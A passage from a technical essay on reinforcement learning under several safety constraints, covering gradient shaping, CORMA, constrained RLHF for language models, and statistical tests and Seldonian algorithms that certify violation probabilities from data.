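4. Multiply its gradient by the share of constraints kept, and use the result in the policy update.

If the method keeps two of three constraints, it takes the gradient of one of them and scales it by two-thirds. On average, the update is the sum of the kept gradients divided by the total number of constraints. The constraints therefore have less influence than in the standard update until their multipliers grow, and some of the gain in reward may come from this reduced influence rather than from removing the right constraints.

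Yao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that earn reward for following a circular path. The two-constraint tasks limit crossing a boundary and moving too fast, and these constraints tend to be redundant. The three-constraint tasks also penalise moving too slowly, which tends to conflict with the speed limit. The table averages the results of four learning algorithms, each with five training runs and 20 test episodes. The number in brackets is the highest ratio of any constraint's cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means a cost exceeded its limit.

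| Robot | Constraints | Sum of all gradients | Gradient shaping | One constraint at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 | 230 (0.84) | 367 (0.92) | 425 (2.21) |
| Ball | 3 | 164 (1.68) | 293 (0.77) | 696 (2.92) |
| Car | 3 | 22 (2.94) | 197 (0.72) | 213 (1.46) |

With two constraints, the drone trained by summing gradients met its limits on average but earned 37% less reward than with gradient shaping, as would be expected from excessive caution. With three constraints, summing the gradients led to both less reward and higher costs, so the constraints themselves cannot explain the poor result. Choosing a constraint at random earned the most reward, but only by exceeding the limits.

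Gradient shaping isn't always safer. For the ball with two constraints, it earned a reward of 250, compared with 238 for the standard update, but its highest cost was 1.10 times the limit, compared with 1.03. The paper's convergence theorem also has an error term that grows with the number of constraints the method drops, so it doesn't guarantee that the final policy satisfies them all.

In another test, Yao and colleagues added constraints with speed thresholds and boundaries close to the existing ones. These near-copies should barely reduce the reward of the best policy. Gradient shaping performed consistently as their number grew, while the standard update struggled to learn safe policies. A long list of overlapping constraints can thus make training harder even if it barely restricts the best policy.

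### Recent results with robots

Adding a third constraint also reduces reward in offline training, where the agent learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on simulated robots under the same three kinds of constraint. The paper's own method trains one small model per constraint to predict how much reward the agent can earn within that constraint's remaining budget. A router model weights these predictions and combines them into a single target, and a final model chooses actions to match it.

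The table shows three of the methods. PDCA uses multipliers, and CORDT is CORMA with a different type of neural network for choosing actions. The recorded episodes set the reward scale, which runs from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is again the highest cost relative to its limit.

| Method | Ball, 2 constraints | Ball, 3 constraints | Car, 2 constraints | Car, 3 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
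| PDCA | 87.7 (0.98) | 78.7 (1.76) | 81.3 (0.97) | 71.6 (1.79) |
| CORDT | 83.5 (0.91) | 80.2 (1.28) | 82.4 (1.16) | 72.4 (0.92) |
| CORMA | 84.8 (0.89) | 80.9 (0.89) | 78.4 (0.98) | 70.8 (0.97) |

With two constraints, PDCA met the limits and earned about three points more reward than CORMA on both robots, so CORMA lost at least that much in training. With three constraints, PDCA exceeded a limit by more than 75% on both robots. On the ball, it also earned less reward than CORMA, which stayed within every limit. The constraints therefore permitted more reward than PDCA earned there, so its shortfall must come from training.

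Adding the third constraint lowered CORMA's reward by 3.9 points on the ball and 7.6 on the car. This drop includes both the reward that must be given up to satisfy the constraint and any extra loss in training. CORDT safely reached 72.4 on the car, so at least 1.6 points of CORMA's shortfall there were avoidable. If the recorded episodes differ between the two versions of a task, the reward scales may also differ slightly.

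Across all ten tasks, CORMA's highest average cost stayed within the limit. A version that fed the budgets directly to the action model, without the separate predictions, exceeded a limit in six. However, CORMA's combination rule can set a reward target higher than one of the constraints appears to allow. For example, if two equally confident models predict achievable rewards of 80 and 60, equal weights give a target of 70. Safety then depends on the router learning to favour the stricter constraint.

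The main results in both *CORMA* and the gradient-shaping study give only the highest average cost, not the cost of every constraint or the share of episodes with any violation. Ni and colleagues plot each cost for a drone with three constraints, and report that CORMA kept all three within budget even for combinations of budgets it had not trained on. A policy can achieve this and still exceed at least one budget in many episodes.

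Other methods separate reward and safety instead of combining them in every update. Zhou and colleagues first improve the robot hand's policy for reward alone, then correct it to meet both safety limits while changing it as little as possible. They report that this satisfied the constraints better than the methods they compared it with, and that task performance was competitive. *ShieldVLA* (2026) similarly separates the two in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It learns to estimate which situations are still safe, pursues reward within them and switches to recovery near unsafe ones. Across five benchmarks, it reduced total safety cost by 57% on average compared with an earlier method, SafeVLA, and raised the task success rate by 0.13. The improvement in both suggests that SafeVLA had lost reward in training, although total cost doesn't show how well each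 constraint was met.

### Language models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. Safe RLHF, a constrained version, adds a second model that scores harmfulness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard objective as maximising helpfulness while keeping the expected harmfulness cost below a threshold. This is a single constraint, even if the harmfulness score covers many kinds of harm.

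A limit on average cost is especially weak when harmless answers can offset harmful ones. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that designers would like to limit the cost of each answer, but many earlier methods limit only the expected cost. In that paper, harmless answers can have negative costs, and the threshold is zero. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, so a model could meet the limit while giving a seriously harmful answer one time in ten. Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a violation using the expected number of violations, does not apply to costs that can be negative.

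Some later work strengthens the single constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text, without retraining the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost constraint and then tests the result. It reports that, on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, this can improve both harmlessness and helpfulness over previous methods. As with the robots, improving both suggests that earlier training had missed some available reward.

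*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) allows several constraints. It divides people's preferences into objectives to optimise and objectives to enforce as constraints, with a separate reward model for each. It focuses on the last iterate, the policy that training ends with, whereas guarantees for Lagrangian methods often cover only an average over many policies. This could reduce the loss from training, but limits on average scores would still not guarantee that the constraints are satisfied jointly. For a joint guarantee, a developer would also have to define when an answer violates each constraint and count the answers that violate at least one. Such counts, published alongside the reward and the cost of each constraint, appear to be rare for language models.

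## Certifying several constraints from data

The delivery robot's operator could compare the four routes because the table gave every violation probability. Normally an operator has to estimate these probabilities from test runs, and a lucky set of runs can make an unsafe policy look safe. The operator therefore has to choose both the tolerance δ and an error level α, which is the largest allowed probability that the test certifies a policy that exceeds δ.

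With δ = 0.10 and α = 0.05, a policy that breaks a condition in more than 10% of episodes passes the test at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a certified policy is safe with probability 0.95. If a workshop submits only unsafe policies, few will pass, but all the certificates it gets will be wrong.

A designer can use the union bound to divide either α or δ among m conditions. Dividing α takes a little more data, while dividing δ among a hundred conditions can take a hundred times as much. The two are easy to mix up because most of the papers below write δ for the error level, which is α here.

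### Testing for no violations

The simplest test runs n episodes and certifies the policy if none of them contains a violation. A policy with violation probability p passes with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the episodes are independent and resemble those in deployment. For any policy above the tolerance, this is less than (1 − δ)^n, so the test respects the error level if

(1 − δ)^n ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ).

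For small tolerances δ, the number of episodes needed is about ln(1/α)/δ. With α = 0.05, the operator needs 59 episodes for δ = 0.05 and 2,995 for δ = 0.001, a tolerance like that of Mowbray and colleagues.

An episode can count as a failure if the policy breaks any of the m conditions at any step. The test then certifies the joint violation probability without any assumption about how violations coincide, and it takes 59 episodes however many conditions there are.

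Suppose the designer instead divides the tolerance equally among a hundred conditions. Each share is 0.0005, and certifying it takes 5,990 violation-free episodes. The same episodes can serve all hundred tests, but if none contains a violation, the designer has certified that the joint violation probability is at most 0.0005, which is a hundred times stricter than intended. A policy with a joint violation probability of 0.01 is well within the tolerance and passes the direct test 55% of the time, but it would almost never complete 5,990 episodes without a violation.

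The table compares this with dividing α, which certifies that each condition separately stays within 0.05.

| Conditions | Episodes if α is divided | Episodes if δ is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 | 598 |
| 100 | 149 | 5,990 |

The difference comes from the formula ln(1/α)/δ. Dividing α by 100 raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 7.6, while dividing δ by 100 multiplies the result by 100.

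Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, also label whole episodes as safe or unsafe, and they keep the violation probability separate from the confidence in it. After they further trained a simulated walking robot in situations whose safety was still uncertain, their bounds on its violation probability narrowed from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18. When there is one parameter to fit and no violation, their printed formula gives a bound of zero however few the episodes, so the direct calculation above is safer in that case.

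### Passing the policies that are safe

A test should also pass most safe policies. For the delivery robot, with a tolerance of 0.10, the zero-violation test takes 29 deliveries. The slow route has a joint violation probability of 0.04, but it passes this test only 31% of the time. A longer test that allows a few violations works better. With 154 deliveries and violations allowed on up to nine of them, the error level is still below 0.05, and the slow route passes 91% of the time.

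The middle and fast routes have joint violation probabilities of exactly 0.10. They satisfy the tolerance, but no test of this kind can pass them more than 5% of the time, because it could not distinguish them from a route at 0.1001. To get a certificate reliably, the designer has to train for a stricter tolerance than the one the test certifies, which lowers the reward. The table gives the best reward at several joint violation probabilities, and roughly how many deliveries the operator needs for a 90% chance of passing.

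| Joint violation probability | Best reward | Test deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.00 | 150 |
| 0.07 | 7.50 | 750 |
| 0.09 | 9.17 | 7,400 |

More test data therefore lets the operator use more of the tolerance. The reward lost by leaving some of the tolerance unused adds to the losses from joint safety, a loose bound and imperfect training.

### Estimating every condition at once

A single count of failed episodes doesn't tell the operator which condition to work on. For that, the operator needs an estimate for each condition, and usually wants all the estimates to be accurate together. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of episodes. It states that the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls below its true mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of m estimates is too low by ε is at most m × exp(−2nε²).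 Setting this equal to α gives

n = ln(m/α) / (2ε²).

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, this is about 3,745 episodes for one condition, 6,623 for ten and 9,501 for a hundred. Each tenfold increase in the number of conditions adds about 2,878 episodes. If the operator also wants to rule out estimates that are too high, m becomes 2m.

These estimates are a poor basis for a joint guarantee. If each of a hundred estimates may be 0.02 too low, their sum may be 2 too low, which makes it useless for bounding a probability, since a probability is at most 1. Keeping the error in the sum within 0.02 would require each estimate to be accurate to 0.0002, which takes about 95 million episodes by the same formula. Counting the episodes with at least one violation gives the joint violation probability to within 0.02 from 3,745 episodes.

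Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires more data than necessary when violations are rare. With a tolerance of 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the operator could use it to certify a policy that fails in at most 3% of 3,745 episodes. An exact binomial calculation supports the same conclusion after 10 violations in 336 episodes.

### Why every test can use the full error level

Suppose the operator sets separate tolerances, 0.001 for entering the restricted zone and 0.10 for a flat battery, and puts the robot into service only if it passes a test for each. Each test can use the full error level α rather than half of it. If the robot is unsafe, it exceeds at least one tolerance, and it passes the test for that tolerance with probability at most α. Requiring it to pass the other test as well can only make its release less likely.

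Statisticians call this the intersection–union argument, because a policy is unsafe if it fails any condition (a union) and is released only if it passes every test (an intersection). The operator needs 2,995 deliveries without entering the zone, with at most nine flat batteries in the first 154. Both tests run at α = 0.05, and halving α would have raised the number of deliveries needed to 3,688.

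Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for a buyer who must decide whether a product meets every standard. His example is upholstery fabric with nine standards, such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. A realistic model of all nine would be very hard to build because some of the measurements are continuous, others are counts, and some are probably correlated. The proof works without such a model because each step involves only one failed standard.

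Berger also shows that, in typical cases, the error level of the whole procedure is exactly α, so the individual tests can't be any more lenient. The worst case is a product that only just fails one standard and easily meets the rest. A wrong release is much less likely when a product fails several standards. For example, with α = 0.05, if two conditions are exactly at their limits and their tests are independent, both pass with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

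Requiring a policy to pass every test makes it more likely that a safe policy is rejected. If ten independent tests each pass a safe policy with probability 0.90, all ten pass it only 35% of the time. The operator can correct this by running longer tests. Too little data leads to more safe policies being rejected, but it doesn't increase the risk of releasing an unsafe one.

If the designer has divided a joint tolerance among a hundred conditions, the argument reduces the number of episodes needed to 5,990, from 15,199 when both δ and α are divided. It cannot reduce the number to 59, because each test must still certify its 0.0005 share of the tolerance.

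### When the error level must be divided

The argument covers one policy, chosen before anyone sees the test data, and one decision that requires every test to pass. An operator who publishes a list of the conditions that passed, even when others failed, makes a separate claim about each. If a hundred conditions are all just over their tolerances, tests at α = 0.05 will wrongly pass about five of them. To make it likely that the whole list is correct, the operator has to divide α among the conditions.

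Testing many candidate policies causes the same problem. If 20 policies are all barely unsafe and their tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64. Dividing α by 20 solves this, but increases the number of episodes in each policy's zero-violation test from 59 to 117. Even with a hundred conditions per policy, the operator divides α by 20 rather than 2,000, because under the intersection–union argument the number of conditions requires no further correction.

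Repeating a failed test also raises the chance of error, even with new data each time. An operator who keeps running batches of 59 episodes until one has no violations will eventually certify almost any policy. One remedy is to decide in advance to allow an error probability of α/2 on the first attempt, α/4 on the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds α. For δ = 0.05, the first three attempts then need 72, 86 and 99 violation-free episodes.

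### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make the test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A typical one has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate policy that promises high reward and is likely to pass the test.
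3. Use the second part to test the candidate against every constraint.
4. Return the candidate if every test passes, and otherwise report "no solution found".

The split matters because the candidate may look safer on the first part of the data than it is. Thomas and colleagues consider an alternative that picks the best policy among all those that appear safe in the data. Its probability of returning an unsafe policy can be as high as α times the number of possible policies, capped at 1.

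For each constraint, the user gives an error level α_i and a function g_i that is at most zero when a policy is acceptable. The algorithm must then return a policy that satisfies each constraint i with probability at least 1 − α_i over the data. Any tolerance is part of the definition of g_i. In one example, g_i is at most zero when a tumour classifier misses a malignant tumour with probability at most 0.001. The tolerance δ is 0.001, and α_i is the highest allowed probability that the algorithm returns a classifier that misses malignant tumours more often than that.

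The definition of a Seldonian algorithm limits the probability of violating each constraint separately. With ten constraints and α_i = 0.05, it allows at least one to fail for up to half of all data sets. Thomas and colleagues advise users to write constraints that must hold together as a single constraint. But the four steps above already give a stronger guarantee than the definition requires, because they return a candidate only if all ten tests pass. By the intersection–union argument, the probability of returning a policy that breaks any constraint is therefore at most 0.05.

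In one reinforcement learning example, a Seldonian algorithm searches for a better policy for dosing insulin in a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint is that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial policy. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that broke this constraint, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often returned policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

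This constraint is relative to the initial policy, so a dangerous initial policy sets a low standard. It can still express joint safety if the user scores each day as −1 when anything undesirable happened and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then ensures, at the chosen error level, that the probability of anything undesirable happening in a day is no higher than under the initial policy.

Testing a new policy on days recorded under an old one takes more data than testing it directly. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to days on which the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to choose the recorded doses. If a weight can be as large as 10, each term in the average can be ten times larger, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee only with a hundred times as many days.

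Many of these algorithms replace Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which needs less data but assumes that the average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call them quasi-Seldonian because the average is only approximately normal. The approximation can fail completely when violations are rare. The t-test adds a multiple of the sample's standard deviation to its average, and both are zero if no episode contains a violation, so two safe episodes would be enough to certify any tolerance. The binomial calculation is the better choice for an operator who counts violations.

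### Testing a language model before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian steps to language models. During training, the method takes the average harmfulness score from its cost model and adds a multiple of the scores' standard deviation, which leaves a margin for the later test. It then runs a t-test on the scores of answers to held-out prompts and returns the model only if the upper limit on the average score is acceptable.

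The researchers set an error level of 0.10 and ran the procedure 30 times on a small model with 1,000 training examples, and it never returned an unsafe model. This is some support for the theorem, since a procedure that failed 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row. However, every candidate passed its test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

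Another experiment used 4,000 held-out examples for the test and tried five limits on the average cost. The high-confidence method met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, but each setting had only one run. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. People who rephrase harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards break this assumption. Errors in the cost model affect both training and the test.

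The method has one constraint, but a developer could extend the test to several risks. The paper compares models on prompts from eight categories, including crime, privacy and physical harm. With a cost model and a limit for each category, the developer could test each category on held-out answers and release the model only if it passes every test. Each test could use the full error level of 0.10. These tests would certify the average cost in each category. To certify the probability that an answer is harmful in any way, the developer would have to count harmful answers. Showing that this probability is at most one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers with no harmful ones at α = 0.05.

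### Improving a policy on every objective

An algorithm can restrict its search to changes that the data support, instead of testing a finished candidate. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) starts from a list of d objectives, which may include safety costs, and episodes recorded under a baseline policy. Its algorithm looks for a policy that, with probability at least 1 − α, does at least as well as the baseline on all d objectives, up to a small error. This probability applies to all the objectives jointly.

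The algorithm uses the data to estimate how uncertain each action is in each state, and limits how far the policy may move towards or away from uncertain actions. It also requires that the change not appear to harm any objective in any state. Within these limits, it trades the objectives against each other according to the user's weights. Without a separate requirement for each objective, a large gain in reward could outweigh a loss in safety.

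The algorithm divides α among the estimates, and Satija and colleagues show that the resulting error grows only with the square root of ln d. For example, if the union bound covers 1,000 state-action pairs, going from one reward signal to a hundred widens Hoeffding's margin for the rewards by about 21%.

The permitted loss can still be large. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an uncertainty limit of 0.01 per state, the theorem allows each objective to fall by up to 20% of its maximum possible value. Because the objectives are expected totals, the guarantee also doesn't limit the joint violation probability unless one objective measures it. Satija and colleagues tested the method on a grid task and on hospital data on treating sepsis with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

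### Staying within the limits while learning

An agent that learns by acting needs a guarantee that covers every policy it tries, including the early ones. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a guarantee for m limits on average cost, assuming that the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. A planetary rover, for instance, might know how it moves but not which places are dangerous.

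The algorithm adds a margin to each estimated reward and each estimated cost, then finds the best policy that meets all the limits. This makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. After N observations of an action in a state, at time t, the margin is

√( ln(SA(m + 1)π²t³ / (3α)) / (2N) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and π is the usual constant, 3.14. This is Hoeffding's formula solved for ε. The algorithm divides α among every state and action, the reward and the m costs, and all time steps. The later steps get smaller shares, so the total never exceeds α.

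Most of the logarithm comes from time. With 400 state-action pairs, t = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the logarithm is 38.5 for one constraint and 42.4 for a hundred, so a hundred constraints need only about 10% more observations for the same margin.

With probability at least 1 − α, every policy the algorithm runs meets every limit. To collect data safely, the algorithm needs a baseline policy known to be safe. It starts each round with this policy, running it for half of the second round, a third of the third and so on. The reward lost this way shrinks as a share of the total as learning continues.

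*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that transition probabilities are known and allows several objectives and several constraints. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies all the constraints, and the gap to the best safe trade-off shrinks in proportion to 1/√(number of episodes). To stay within the limits from the start, the algorithm must be given one policy that meets every limit with room to spare, along with that policy's value on each constraint. If it is given neither, it exceeds the limits during an initial phase, but the total excess doesn't grow with the length of training.

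The "zero constraint violation" guarantee applies to constraints on expected costs, so a robot limited to an expected 0.10 breaches per delivery may still enter the restricted zone on one delivery in ten.

### How much data several constraints need

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, calculate how many samples are enough to learn a good policy when the transition probabilities are unknown. Their first algorithm samples every action in every state equally often and then plans with the estimated model. For m constraints and episodes of T steps, the total number of samples is

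(256/ε²) × S²AT³ × ln(12(m + 2)SAT/α).

With probability at least 1 − α, the resulting policy earns within ε of the best possible reward, and each expected cost exceeds its limit by at most ε. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm because the proof applies the union bound to α. With 100 states, four actions, 100 steps and α = 0.05, going from one constraint to 100 increases the number of samples by about 21%. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues conclude that the number of constraints is not a major concern.

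The other factors are a greater concern. For the same problem with one constraint and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 18 quadrillion samples. That many samples are sufficient but may be far more than necessary, so the theorem is more useful for comparing problems than for planning an experiment.

The conclusion about constraints also assumes that ε stays the same as the number of constraints grows. A designer who wants a firm limit of 0.05 on an expected count can train with a limit of 0.03 and ε = 0.02. If the designer has divided a joint tolerance of 0.05 among a hundred conditions, each limit is 0.0005 and ε must be even smaller, for example 0.0002. Because the number of samples scales with 1/ε², it increases by a factor of 10,000. A designer who uses the safety flag to merge the conditions into one cost can keep ε at 0.02, but this doubles the number of states.
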